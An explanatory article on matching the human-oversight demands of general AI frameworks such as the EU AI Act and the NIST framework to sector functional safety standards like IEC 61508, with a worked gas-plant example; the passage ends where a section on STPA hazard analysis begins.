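# Mapping general human-AI safety frameworks onto sector safety standards

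## What is being matched, and why is it difficult?

A mapping between AI safety frameworks and sector safety standards records how each requirement in one document relates to requirements and evidence in another. General frameworks, such as the European Union's 2024 AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), address AI safety or human oversight in all sectors. Established sector standards each cover safety in a single industry, such as process plants, railways, aircraft, cars or medical devices. A company that installs an AI system in a gas plant may have to work with both kinds of document, which look very different.

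A typical principle in a general framework is that the overseer, the person whose job is to monitor the system, should be able to stop it. Article 14 of the AI Act contains a version of this for high-risk systems. The principle does not specify a response time, a tolerable failure rate or a test.

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives a worked example of a requirement from an oil and gas facility, called hydrocarbon point gas detection. The function starts when gas reaches a detector and ends when the control logic has turned the measurement into an alarm or a shutdown command. In most areas the first alarm limit can be no higher than 20% of the lowest concentration that will burn. The detector should respond in under five seconds, and the alarm should reach the operator's screen less than two seconds after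 the gas passes the limit. The chance that the function fails when gas arrives must be below one in a hundred. Engineers also have to set an interval for proof tests, the periodic tests that look for hidden dangerous failures. An inspector could fail the facility on any of these numbers, but would have to decide what stopping means and how fast it has to happen before failing an AI system on "the overseer can stop it."

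### From a hazard to a requirement

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, such as a spinning blade that someone has to clean. Risk combines how often harm would occur with how bad it would be. For a hazardous event *i*, Lundteigen writes this as Risk*ᵢ* = F*ᵢ* × C*ᵢ*, where F*ᵢ* is the frequency or probability of the event and C*ᵢ* is the range of its possible consequences. Because risk cannot be reduced to zero, "safe" means that the risk is below a level that people have agreed to tolerate. That level depends on the setting. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of an aircraft whose tolerable risk differs between commercial and military service.

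The International Electrotechnical Commission's short guide to IEC 61508, the parent of many sector standards, uses the example of a blade protected by a hinged cover (IEC, 2004). The hazard analysis shows that lifting the cover by 5 mm must cut the motor and apply a brake, and that the blade must stop within one second. This is the safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. A risk assessment then determines the required safety integrity, meaning how reliably the function must work. This depends on whether a failure would bruise the operator's hand or amputate it, and on whether operators lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

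Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed. It includes a sensor that switches off an overheating motor, but not the motor's heat-resistant insulation, even though both guard against the same hazard. This distinction comes up early in a mapping because many duties in general frameworks, such as keeping records or training staff, are not functions. They may still match the rules on documentation and competence that accompany a safety function.

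IEC 61508 sets out a safety lifecycle of 16 phases, from first concept to decommissioning. Lundteigen sorts these into four groups: analysing risk and setting requirements; designing and building; planning; and operating, maintaining and modifying the system. The last group can cover 10 to 30 years, during which the owner records failures and recalculates whether the safety function still meets its target.

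Verification and validation recur along the way. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a piece of work fulfils its requirements, such as a brake stopping the blade within one second. Validation confirms that the system fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use, for example that the guard protects the people who clean this machine in this factory. A device can pass verification but fail validation. In Lundteigen's example, only one or two of the available measuring principles may give the true level in a tank, so a perfectly reliable level sensor of the wrong type is still unsafe.

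### The four integrity levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function needed less than once a year on average, each level corresponds to a range of values for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when needed.

| Level | PFD (from, up to but not including) | Risk reduction factor (1/PFD) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
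| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

Suppose a shutdown function has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005, which lies in the SIL 2 band. On average, it fails once in 200 demands. If there is one demand a year, it fails to prevent the hazardous event about once in 200 years. Functions that face more frequent demands or run continuously are banded by dangerous failures per hour instead, and their SIL 2 band runs from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶.

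Lundteigen explains that levels are kept alongside the probability because the probability rests on failure data and models that may be too optimistic, and does not cover every type of failure. Faults introduced by a wrong specification or a software error are especially hard to include in the calculation. So a SIL is also a measure of required effort. A SIL 3 function must meet stricter rules than a SIL 1 function on hardware redundancy, software methods, tools and working procedures, whatever its calculated PFD.

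### One family and some outsiders

IEC 61508 first appeared in 1998. Manufacturers can use it directly, and many sector committees have based their own standards on it.

| Sector | Main standards | Relation to IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| Process plants, oil and gas | IEC 61511 | Derived from it |
| Machinery | IEC 62061, ISO 13849 | The first derives from it; the second has older roots |
| Nuclear power | IEC 61513 | Derived from it |
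| Cars | ISO 26262 | Derived from it |
| Railways | EN 50126, EN 50128, EN 50129 | Derived from it |
| Aircraft software | DO-178C | Separate origin |
| Medical electrical equipment | IEC 60601 series | Separate origin |

Accounts differ on whether aviation standards derive from IEC 61508. The National Academies list DO-178C among the standards that expand on it, while Lundteigen shows the aviation standards as relevant to it but not based on it. Lundteigen's account is more accurate, since the previous version of DO-178C, DO-178B, came out in 1992, six years before IEC 61508. IEC 61508 explicitly does not serve as a parent standard for medical equipment that complies with IEC 60601, as the excerpt from the Estonian standards body EVS (2010) confirms.

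Even related standards can use safety levels that are not interchangeable. Carmakers, for example, use their own scale, ASIL A to D, and engineers have no agreed way to convert it to SILs.

Mappings also go stale quickly if they cite clauses without naming the edition. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force, but voting on the third, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The third edition's scope now includes a clarification on AI, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date. In the nuclear sector, a 2026 edition of IEC 61513 has already replaced the 2011 edition (IEC, 2026).

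### Who would use a mapping

Manufacturers have the most direct interest, because authorities can keep a product off the market if it lacks evidence of safety. A firm that sells one controller to several industries often has it certified to IEC 61508 by a third party such as TÜV or Exida, and its customers build on that certificate. If the controller gains a machine-learning component, the firm may also need a file of evidence for AI law, and it would rather not produce the same evidence twice. Assessors, by contrast, worry about accepting a test report from one assessment as proof of something the test didn't cover. For regulators, the most useful part of a mapping may be its blank cells, which mark hazards that neither document covers.

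The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a workshop where Mark Peters of Battelle, a US research organisation, suggested adapting AI risk measures from established approaches such as nuclear safety frameworks.

### Where the match slips

*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written by members of the safety technology unit at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, finds that general AI approaches fail in one of two ways. Some reduce risk assessment to testing a model's predictions in laboratory-like conditions. Others list so many factors that showing compliance, let alone control, becomes very hard in practice. The NIST framework and its playbooks, for example, amount to a matrix of hundreds of entries. In both cases, the analysis loses its connection to the place where the AI will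 operate. A long list is reasonable in a framework meant for organisations of every kind, but it gives a plant engineer no way to tell which entries are relevant to a gas explosion. The paper proposes treating AI as one more element in a plant's existing safety barriers, but it reports no trial of this alternative, so it is stronger evidence for the problem than for its solution.

Part of the difficulty is that the AI Act and safety engineering define risk similarly but classify it differently. Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which any safety engineer would recognise. Ringstad and colleagues are therefore somewhat harsh in holding that the Act ties risk to threats to societal and human values, while their own field means a spill, fire or explosion that injures or kills several people, seriously harms the environment or destroys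 major assets. They acknowledge that the Act's high-risk category includes critical infrastructure. Under the Act, however, a system's class depends largely on its intended use, whereas a safety engineer estimates how often a particular event would happen and compares the result with a criterion. A recruitment tool that discriminates and a faulty safety component in a gas network can both count as high-risk, but their harms have no common unit, and no calculation can convert a high-risk classification into a safety integrity level such as SIL 2.

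The documents also differ in what they are used to assess. An AI evaluation often scores a model, and a certificate usually covers a product. A SIL applies to a single safety function in its setting, including everything the function needs to work. The IEC states that functional safety cannot be determined without considering the whole system and its environment. Missy Cummings of George Mason University made the same point about AI at the National Academies workshop. Her example was Cruise, which expanded its self-driving cars into San Francisco without enough training on articulated buses. Evidence from one setting did not carry over to the next, even though the product was the same.

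The stop button shows how much a match depends on where a standard draws the boundary of a safety function. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020) recommends SIL 2 for starting emergency shutdown or fire-and-gas functions by hand. That function begins after someone pushes the button and ends when the safety logic generates its output signal. The SIL 2 figure therefore doesn't cover the valves that must then close, or whether the person noticed the problem, understood it and decided in time. This entry matches only the button's part in "the overseer can stop the system", so the overseer's part still needs a match.

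IEC's guide draws the boundary more widely, counting any critical actions of a human operator as part of the safety-related system. The narrower boundary is easy to miss, and it bears on another criticism in the Equinor paper, that general approaches rely too heavily on people as the ultimate barrier and assume that meaningful oversight is feasible. A SIL 2 rating for a button does not test whether such oversight is feasible.

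Another difficulty is deciding what counts as compliance. Much of the NIST framework consists of activities for an organisation to carry out, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation could carry out all of them without producing a failure rate. Sector standards combine targets that a system either meets or misses with other requirements, including organisational ones. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association stresses that its minimum SILs are one part of complying with IEC 61511. The company must also manage functional safety as an organisation, provide enough hardware redundancy, and avoid and control systematic faults, which recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design or the procedure.

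The guideline's developers based those minimum levels on the PFD they estimated typical equipment could achieve, using reliability data that industry experience had borne out, rather than on a new calculation of tolerable risk. An operator who meets all of them must still carry out a quantitative risk assessment, because the levels do not ensure that the whole facility meets its risk criteria. (These details come from revision 4; Offshore Norge's *Recommended guidelines for the Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511* has since reached revision 06.) A mapping entry that reads only "SIL 2" therefore does not specify whether the match is to the failure probability, the engineering work that the level requires, or a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

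## What do general frameworks ask of a human overseer?

A SIL 2 rating for a stop button covers the button but not the person who decides whether to press it, so a mapping also needs a matching requirement for that person. Article 14 of the AI Act describes that person's job for high-risk systems, and several research groups have tried to turn the description into a role that an organisation could design and check.

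### Article 14, item by item

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the text in force on 27 July 2026, which mainly places a duty on providers, the firms that put an AI system on the market or into service. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

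Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". To see what this list leaves open, suppose a gas plant installs a high-risk AI system that reads sensor data and recommends when to shut down a compressor.

Item (a) of Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. To meet this requirement, the plant might give overseers a one-page list of conditions in which the model does badly, or train them until they can predict the model's mistakes on sample cases. Article 14 does not provide a test for whether the list is enough, or limit how many compressors one person can watch or for how long.

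Item (b) requires that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. An overseer who understood automation bias but still accepted nearly every wrong recommendation would arguably satisfy this item, though not the general requirement that oversight be effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the item as out of place among more technical ones and notes that automation bias is only one of many psychological problems that affect overseers, along with exhaustion, low motivation and other biases.

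Item (c) requires that the overseer be able to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "80%", the overseer has to know whether this is the chance that the compressor will fail or the model's confidence in its own recommendation. The item sets no acceptable rate of misreadings. Sterz and colleagues note that it also omits the system's input, which can matter just as much. If a vibration sensor is faulty, an overseer could interpret the recommendation correctly and still make a mistake by following it.

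Item (d) covers deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output. It does not specify how long the overseer has to act or what should replace the rejected output. Some physical effects also cannot be reversed. For example, an operator can restart a compressor but cannot recover gas that has escaped. Rejecting good recommendations adds risk too, so a complete requirement would need to set tolerable rates for both wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting outputs.

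Item (e), intervening in the system or stopping it so that it halts "in a safe state", is the most concrete of the five, but it does not set a response time or define a safe state. Article 14 specifies a number of overseers only in paragraph 5, which requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. That rule has exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

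Deployers are largely responsible for ensuring that overseers are competent. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Article 26 does not specify a qualification or amount of training.

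All five items in Article 14(4) concern what an overseer is able to do, not how often the overseer fails to do it. A mapping can therefore match them to design requirements, such as rules about displays or alarms, but not to a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

A European standard now in preparation may close some of the gaps. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft prEN 18229-3, has clauses on the reaction timeframe, overload, testing for automation bias and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The public enquiry on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Because the draft is not specific to any sector, the reaction time in seconds for a compressor will probably still have to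 come from another source. Sterz and colleagues caution that compliance with such a standard creates only a presumption, and that in a dispute a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems, both treat human oversight as a set of tasks for an organisation. Under the NIST framework, the organisation defines roles and responsibilities for oversight (Govern 3.2), documents the system's knowledge limits (Map 2.2), assesses operators' proficiency (Map 3.4) and defines its oversight processes (Map 3.5). It also sets up ways to override or deactivate a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use (Manage 2.4). ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to ensure that the people concerned are competent, and its annex contains controls on roles, responsible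 use and the monitoring of systems in operation. Neither document sets a response time or an error rate for an overseer.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues start from the view that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to establish a sufficient causal connection to the system, its output or its effects, whichever is relevant. A person working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. A broken stop button or an objection that colleagues ignore by default gives no causal power.

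Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation, including the state of the system, the risk, the available interventions and their likely effects. Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove self-control, and so can a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander, such as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles for hours. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce risk while giving suitable weight to other interests.

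Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition under which a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An overseer whose stop button does not work is therefore not morally responsible for failing to stop the machine, even if stopping it is part of their job description. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a legal definition, but it is a useful check on organisations that appoint an overseer mainly to have someone to blame.

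Most of Article 14(4) fits these conditions. Items (d) and (e) correspond to causal power and self-control, items (a) and (c) to epistemic access, and item (b) to both epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart, because the law deals with actions rather than motives, but a conflict of roles can easily undermine such intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and correct unfairness in an AI system's ratings, but can correct it only by inviting people who look less suitable. A plant overseer whose bonus depends on uninterrupted production would have a similar problem. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops, suggests that interface designers can help a little by making the work motivating and satisfying, which may make good intentions more likely,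 though they cannot keep out people with bad ones.

Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors in the technology, the person and the environment that help or hinder oversight. Training is the only factor they connect to all four conditions. Accountability can do both. Overseers who must justify themselves may pay closer attention, but they may also let a bad output stand to avoid writing a report on the override. The list is a conceptual proposal, and they acknowledge that many of its links still need empirical research.

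The word "sufficient" is difficult to map onto a sector standard. Sterz and colleagues defend its vagueness because different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power, and they leave open how much effectiveness is enough. A sector standard has to set that threshold. The gas detection requirement in Lundteigen's chapter does so for one small part of epistemic access by limiting how long an alarm may take to reach the operator's screen.

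### From one overseer to an organisation

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions but treats oversight as work that is often distributed across people, levels of a hierarchy or separate organisations. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people, who may have technological support, monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should.

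In general frameworks, oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which correspond to the two terms in Lundteigen's risk formula. Calculating that reduction requires an estimate of what would have happened without the overseer. Gaube and colleagues list methods for evaluating oversight as one of the field's open problems.

Effectiveness can also be defined more or less ambitiously. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection demands more, because the overseer has to spot bad output while the system appears to be working. Synergy demands the most, because people have to reject wrong output and trust correct output reliably enough that person and machine together outperform either alone. A mapping should record which of these a requirement assumes, since an overseer who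 can take over after an alarm may be unable to find errors that don't trigger one.

The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, any people who carry out the task with it, and the surrounding organisation. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans, this layer includes the radiologists who read the scans and the clinical protocols they follow. The oversight layer has a parallel structure, with an oversight task, overseers, their organisation and any supporting technology. People are assigned to layers by role, so a radiologist who uses the AI tool and corrects its mistakes belongs to both.

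Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three further layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they cause harm. A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns and prevents future harm. A system designer notices that performance has drifted over many scans and retrains the model.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

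Overseers in each layer go through the same loop. They monitor the task layer, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, and decide whether to intervene. If they intervene, they monitor the effects. Overseers can also pass a problem to another layer. For example, the radiologist may override one wrong result and report it to people who can suspend the tool.

Monitoring has three preconditions. The relevant cues must be available in time. The overseer must notice them, though poor displays, too many alerts or poor training can stop them from doing so. The overseer must also interpret the cues correctly as signs of a likely or serious problem. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of picking out meaningful cues from irrelevant ones. This approach suits safety engineering because investigators can count missed signals and false alarms.

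To intervene, an overseer must be capable of acting, which takes authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with other overseers. The intervention must also be feasible at that moment, which depends on how often it is necessary, how much effort and money it takes, how urgent it is and what harm a wrong intervention could do. For example, a shutdown that stops production for a day may be technically available but hard to use on weak evidence.

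### Filling in the template

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template with fields for each part of the task layer, each oversight layer and each step of the loop. Small teams of co-authors then completed it for four domains they knew well. This shows that experts can fill in the template, but it is not evidence that organisations using it have fewer accidents.

In the hiring case, an AI system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English and can lower their scores. The hiring manager oversees individual results with a tool that warns about audio quality and word error rates. A technician monitors performance across groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Writing down these roles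 revealed that two formally designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

In air traffic control, AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecast flight paths and possible collisions, and recommend routes that avoid conflicts. Controllers exercise oversight as part of their ordinary work, whenever they accept or reject a recommendation. They can also modify a recommendation, check it with a pilot or supervisor, or disable a function and return to manual procedures. The completed template lists heavy workload and unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as ways oversight can fail.

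This case also shows a problem with the stop button in Article 14. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so switching off the AI system is safe only if something else keeps them apart. Many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft.

Automated insulin delivery has a more unusual real-time overseer, usually the patient and sometimes a parent or school nurse. A glucose sensor, a pump and a control algorithm adjust the background insulin dose of a person with type 1 diabetes, often during sleep. The overseer can override a suggested dose, check the sensor with a finger-prick test or turn off the automation. Clinicians review the accumulated data about every three months. One of the main risks is severe hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. It can cause seizures and loss of consciousness, which can disable the overseer just when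 intervention is most urgent. A louder alarm would not solve this for a patient living alone, so a mapping would have to find another safeguard. This case does not include a completed compliance layer.

For the head-scan tool, the template separates errors a radiologist can catch in one patient from errors that only appear across many patients, such as a bias against a particular patient group. Senior radiologists and safety teams look for the second kind in weekly or monthly reviews. In the real-time layer, the team recorded that the safeguards can also mislead, because a highlighted region or confidence score meant to help the radiologist find the tool's mistakes may itself be wrong.

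According to Gaube and colleagues, the exercise clarified who was responsible for what and revealed dependencies that people might otherwise have overlooked. It also showed that a useful answer needs people who know the work, the technology and the governance rules. But none of the four completed templates gives a maximum time for an intervention or a tolerable rate of missed errors. In the hiring case, overseers decide at their own discretion, even though the template has a place for decision thresholds. So a completed template can structure a mapping, but the engineering values have to come from elsewhere.

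### More risk, more human involvement?

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes a more direct way to link oversight to risk. It rates how much an AI system's output influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The second rating accounts for the severity of harm, its probability and the chance of detecting the error in time. A matrix combines the two ratings.

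| Influence of the AI system | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | Medium-high risk | High risk |
| Medium | Low-medium risk | Medium risk | Medium-high risk |
| Low | Low risk | Low-medium risk | Medium risk |

High risk calls for a human in command, who keeps primary authority and uses the AI system only as decision support. Medium to medium-high risk calls for a human in the loop, who approves output before anyone acts on it. Low to medium risk calls for a human on the loop, who supervises a system that runs by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. Kandikatla and Radeljić apply this to decisions within several sectors. For example, fraud detection and predictive maintenance can run with a human on the loop, while shutting down production needs a human in the loop or in command.

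The scheme is quick to use, but its boundaries are loosely defined. Medium risk falls under two kinds of oversight. Credit approval typically needs a human in the loop in the general discussion, but a human in command in the worked example about bank loans. The scheme is also somewhat circular, because putting a human in command reduces the AI system's influence, which lowers the rating that called for a human in command.

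A more serious problem is that the matrix doesn't account for the time human review takes. Kandikatla and Radeljić would require human confirmation or command for collision avoidance in autonomous vehicles, but a car travelling at 100 km/h covers almost 28 metres a second, so waiting for confirmation could cause a crash. They acknowledge elsewhere that review can delay urgent decisions.

IEC 61508 also becomes stricter as risk rises, but it requires a more reliable safety function, whereas Kandikatla and Radeljić call for more human involvement. The two approaches are equivalent only if more involvement makes the outcome correspondingly safer, which depends on how well people monitor AI.

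### The demands in a form that can be matched

Each demand below appears in at least two of the general frameworks. The demands are worded as conditions that an assessor could check, and the last column lists the details that a sector standard, or the company applying it, would have to supply.

| Demand | Where it appears | Details still needed |
|---|---|---|
| A named person has the oversight role and the authority to act | Article 26, NIST, Gaube and colleagues | Powers, reporting line, cover for absences |
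| The overseer knows the task and the AI system's limits | Articles 14(4)(a) and 26, NIST, Sterz and colleagues | Qualifications, training, periodic tests |
| Signs of a developing hazard reach the overseer in time | Sterz and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues | Signals, alarm limits, maximum delay |
| The overseer notices these signs and interprets them correctly | Article 14(4)(a) and (c), Gaube and colleagues | Display rules, tolerable rates of misses and false alarms |
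| The overseer does not accept wrong output out of habit | Article 14(4)(b) (awareness only), Sterz and colleagues | A test with planted errors and a pass mark |
| The overseer has enough time and attention | Sterz and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues | Systems per person, length of shift, other duties |
| No other duty or incentive discourages intervention | Sterz and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues | Rules on independence and production targets |
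| The overseer can reject or correct an output | Article 14(4)(d), NIST, Kandikatla and Radeljić | Criteria, time limit, what replaces the output |
| The overseer can stop the AI system without creating a new hazard | Article 14(4)(e), Gaube and colleagues | Definition of the safe state, response time, PFD of the stop function, backup |
| Someone reviews performance over time and acts on the findings | Article 26, NIST, Gaube and colleagues | Records, review interval, threshold for suspending use |

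## How is a mapping made?

An analyst can fill in the details that general frameworks leave open by comparing documents clause by clause, by starting from the accident the overseer is supposed to prevent, or by starting from the protection a site already has. These methods give different enough results that it is worth trying all three on one example.

Suppose a gas plant gives its control-room operators an AI tool for handling gas leaks. When dozens of alarms go off at once, the tool reads the gas detectors, pressure sensors and wind data, estimates where gas is escaping, and recommends either an emergency shutdown or continued operation. The tool cannot close a valve, so an operator starts the shutdown by pushing a button, a function for which the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association recommends SIL 2. Suppose also that the tool counts as high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14 applies. The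 tool's most dangerous mistake would be to classify a real leak as a detector fault and recommend continued operation. The requirement to map is that "the overseer can intervene" when the tool makes this mistake.

### Comparing clause by clause

A crosswalk is a table that pairs clauses in one document with clauses in another. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe NIST's method for making one in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477). The document deals with cybersecurity and privacy, but they expect the method to work for other subjects. They criticize many existing mappings for recording only that two items are related, which leaves readers to study both documents to find out whether the items are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap.

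A mapping starts with a written use case, which states who will use the mapping and why, what types of item it compares, in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be. For the gas plant, the use case might be that safety engineers need to know which existing plant requirements help to meet Article 14(4), and which of its demands no plant requirement addresses. Scarfone and colleagues recommend capturing the strongest direct relationships, because a table full of weak links loses its value. That suits a reader who wants pointers to further guidance, but a safety engineer also needs a row for every demand without a match, because otherwise the table won't show the gaps.

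Next, the analyst chooses a set of relation types. One such set has five relations taken from set theory. In the table below, A is a demand in a general framework and B is a requirement the plant already meets. The last column adds what each relation would mean for the plant.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Work left on A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Same content, perhaps in different words | None beyond the evidence for B |
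| Subset of | B contains everything in A and more | None beyond the evidence for B |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B and more | The part of A outside B |
| Intersects with | They overlap, but each has content the other lacks | The part of A outside B |
| No relationship | They have no content in common | All of A |

Each relation also needs a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the wording of two items), semantic (comparing their meaning) or functional (comparing what happens when someone carries them out). Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical clauses on managing identities, one for authorised "users" and the other for authorised "individuals". The clauses only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people.

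The choice of rationale makes a large difference for the gas-leak tool. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the overseer be able to stop the AI system, and the plant has an emergency stop. A syntactic comparison would match the two because their wording overlaps. But the plant's button stops the gas and leaves the AI tool running, while switching off the tool would leave the gas flowing, so the two have no functional relationship. A safety mapping should therefore use the functional rationale wherever it can.

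Article 14(4)(d), on disregarding or overriding the output, partly matches the button, which gives the operator a way to act against the tool's advice. The button's requirement does not cover recognising in time that the advice is wrong, and Article 14 does not cover the SIL 2 target or the proof tests. The relation is therefore "intersects with", which on its own does not show what the overlap is.

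This will usually be the result of comparing an AI framework with a plant standard. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set relations mainly for documents that resemble each other, such as two editions of one standard, where few pairs merely intersect. For less similar documents, they offer relations based on support. One item can support another as an example of how to achieve it, as an integral part of it, or as a prerequisite. In this plant, a working button is integral to overriding the tool, because an operator who rejects the tool's advice has no other way to shut the plant down.

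The support relations also include "contrary", for items that contradict each other. For example, a plant might forbid operators to cancel an automatic shutdown once it has begun, while an AI policy might require that a person can take control at any time. An analyst limited to the five set relations would have to record this conflict as an overlap or as no relationship, and either entry would hide it.

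Finally, the analyst evaluates the pairs. Scarfone and colleagues suggest having other experts review a sample first, writing down the reason for every relation, and also looking at pairs in the opposite direction. Starting from the plant's side, for example, the analyst finds that the proof test of the shutdown function has no counterpart in Article 14, which raises the question of whether the operator's ability to spot wrong advice also needs a periodic test.

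### From legal duties to checks

A crosswalk can also link a law to the checks that would show compliance with it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) groups the Act's duties for high-risk systems under 11 requirements. Seven follow the principles in the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the other four cover quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. The paper breaks these 11 requirements down into 48 sub-requirements and attaches 66 verification activities, drawing on ISO standards, data protection law, an audit manual and research papers.

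Each activity is either a control, which checks governance, documents or safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves under specified conditions. Each activity also has one or more targets: the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. These labels show what kind of evidence the mapping requires. Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests, and all seven under human oversight are controls.

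For the manual override control, for example, an assessor confirms that a human operator can take over the AI system at any time. For the gas-leak tool, an assessor might confirm this after seeing the override button, without finding out whether operators press it when the tool advises against doing so. Three of the seven oversight activities concern consent, user preferences and opting out, which matter little in a control room. None concerns automation bias, although Article 14(4)(b) mentions it.

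The paper's case study is an AI system that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer. According to its entry for manual override, engineers and operators can override the system's decisions and relabel data during development, whereas the activity is about operation. This may be the only override there was to describe, because the Scania project is still under way, but a reader who sees only that the cell is filled would not notice that the entry covers a different stage.

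Buscemi and colleagues deliberately left out functional safety, medical and automotive standards, including IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, because the Act does not use them to classify risk. They encourage others to extend the mapping to particular sectors. The mapping currently links a legal duty to a type of check, but the plant would still have to supply the criterion for passing it.

### A full table and an uncontrolled hazard

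The plant could fill in every row of the table with true entries: a button for the override duty, a SIL 2 rating for the button, training certificates for the competence duty and a log for the record-keeping duty. None of these entries would address the case where an operator reads "detector fault" on the screen during a leak, believes it and leaves the gas flowing.

Meeting a real safety standard in full can have the same result. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, which an AI perception system helps to identify. Under ISO 26262, unintended activation of the feature received no integrity level, because the driver was still responsible for controlling the car. But under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that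 can arise without any fault, the feature had a hazard that could cause severe injuries and needed further assessment.

A company could therefore satisfy the first standard for this feature and leave the hazard untreated. The example is an illustration, since Abbaspour and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that the remaining risk was above the acceptable limit. It is still a warning for anyone mapping human oversight, because the hazard was rated low partly on the assumption that a person would intervene.

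### Starting from the hazard

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts use it to find ways that control over a system can become unsafe, including when every component works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps.

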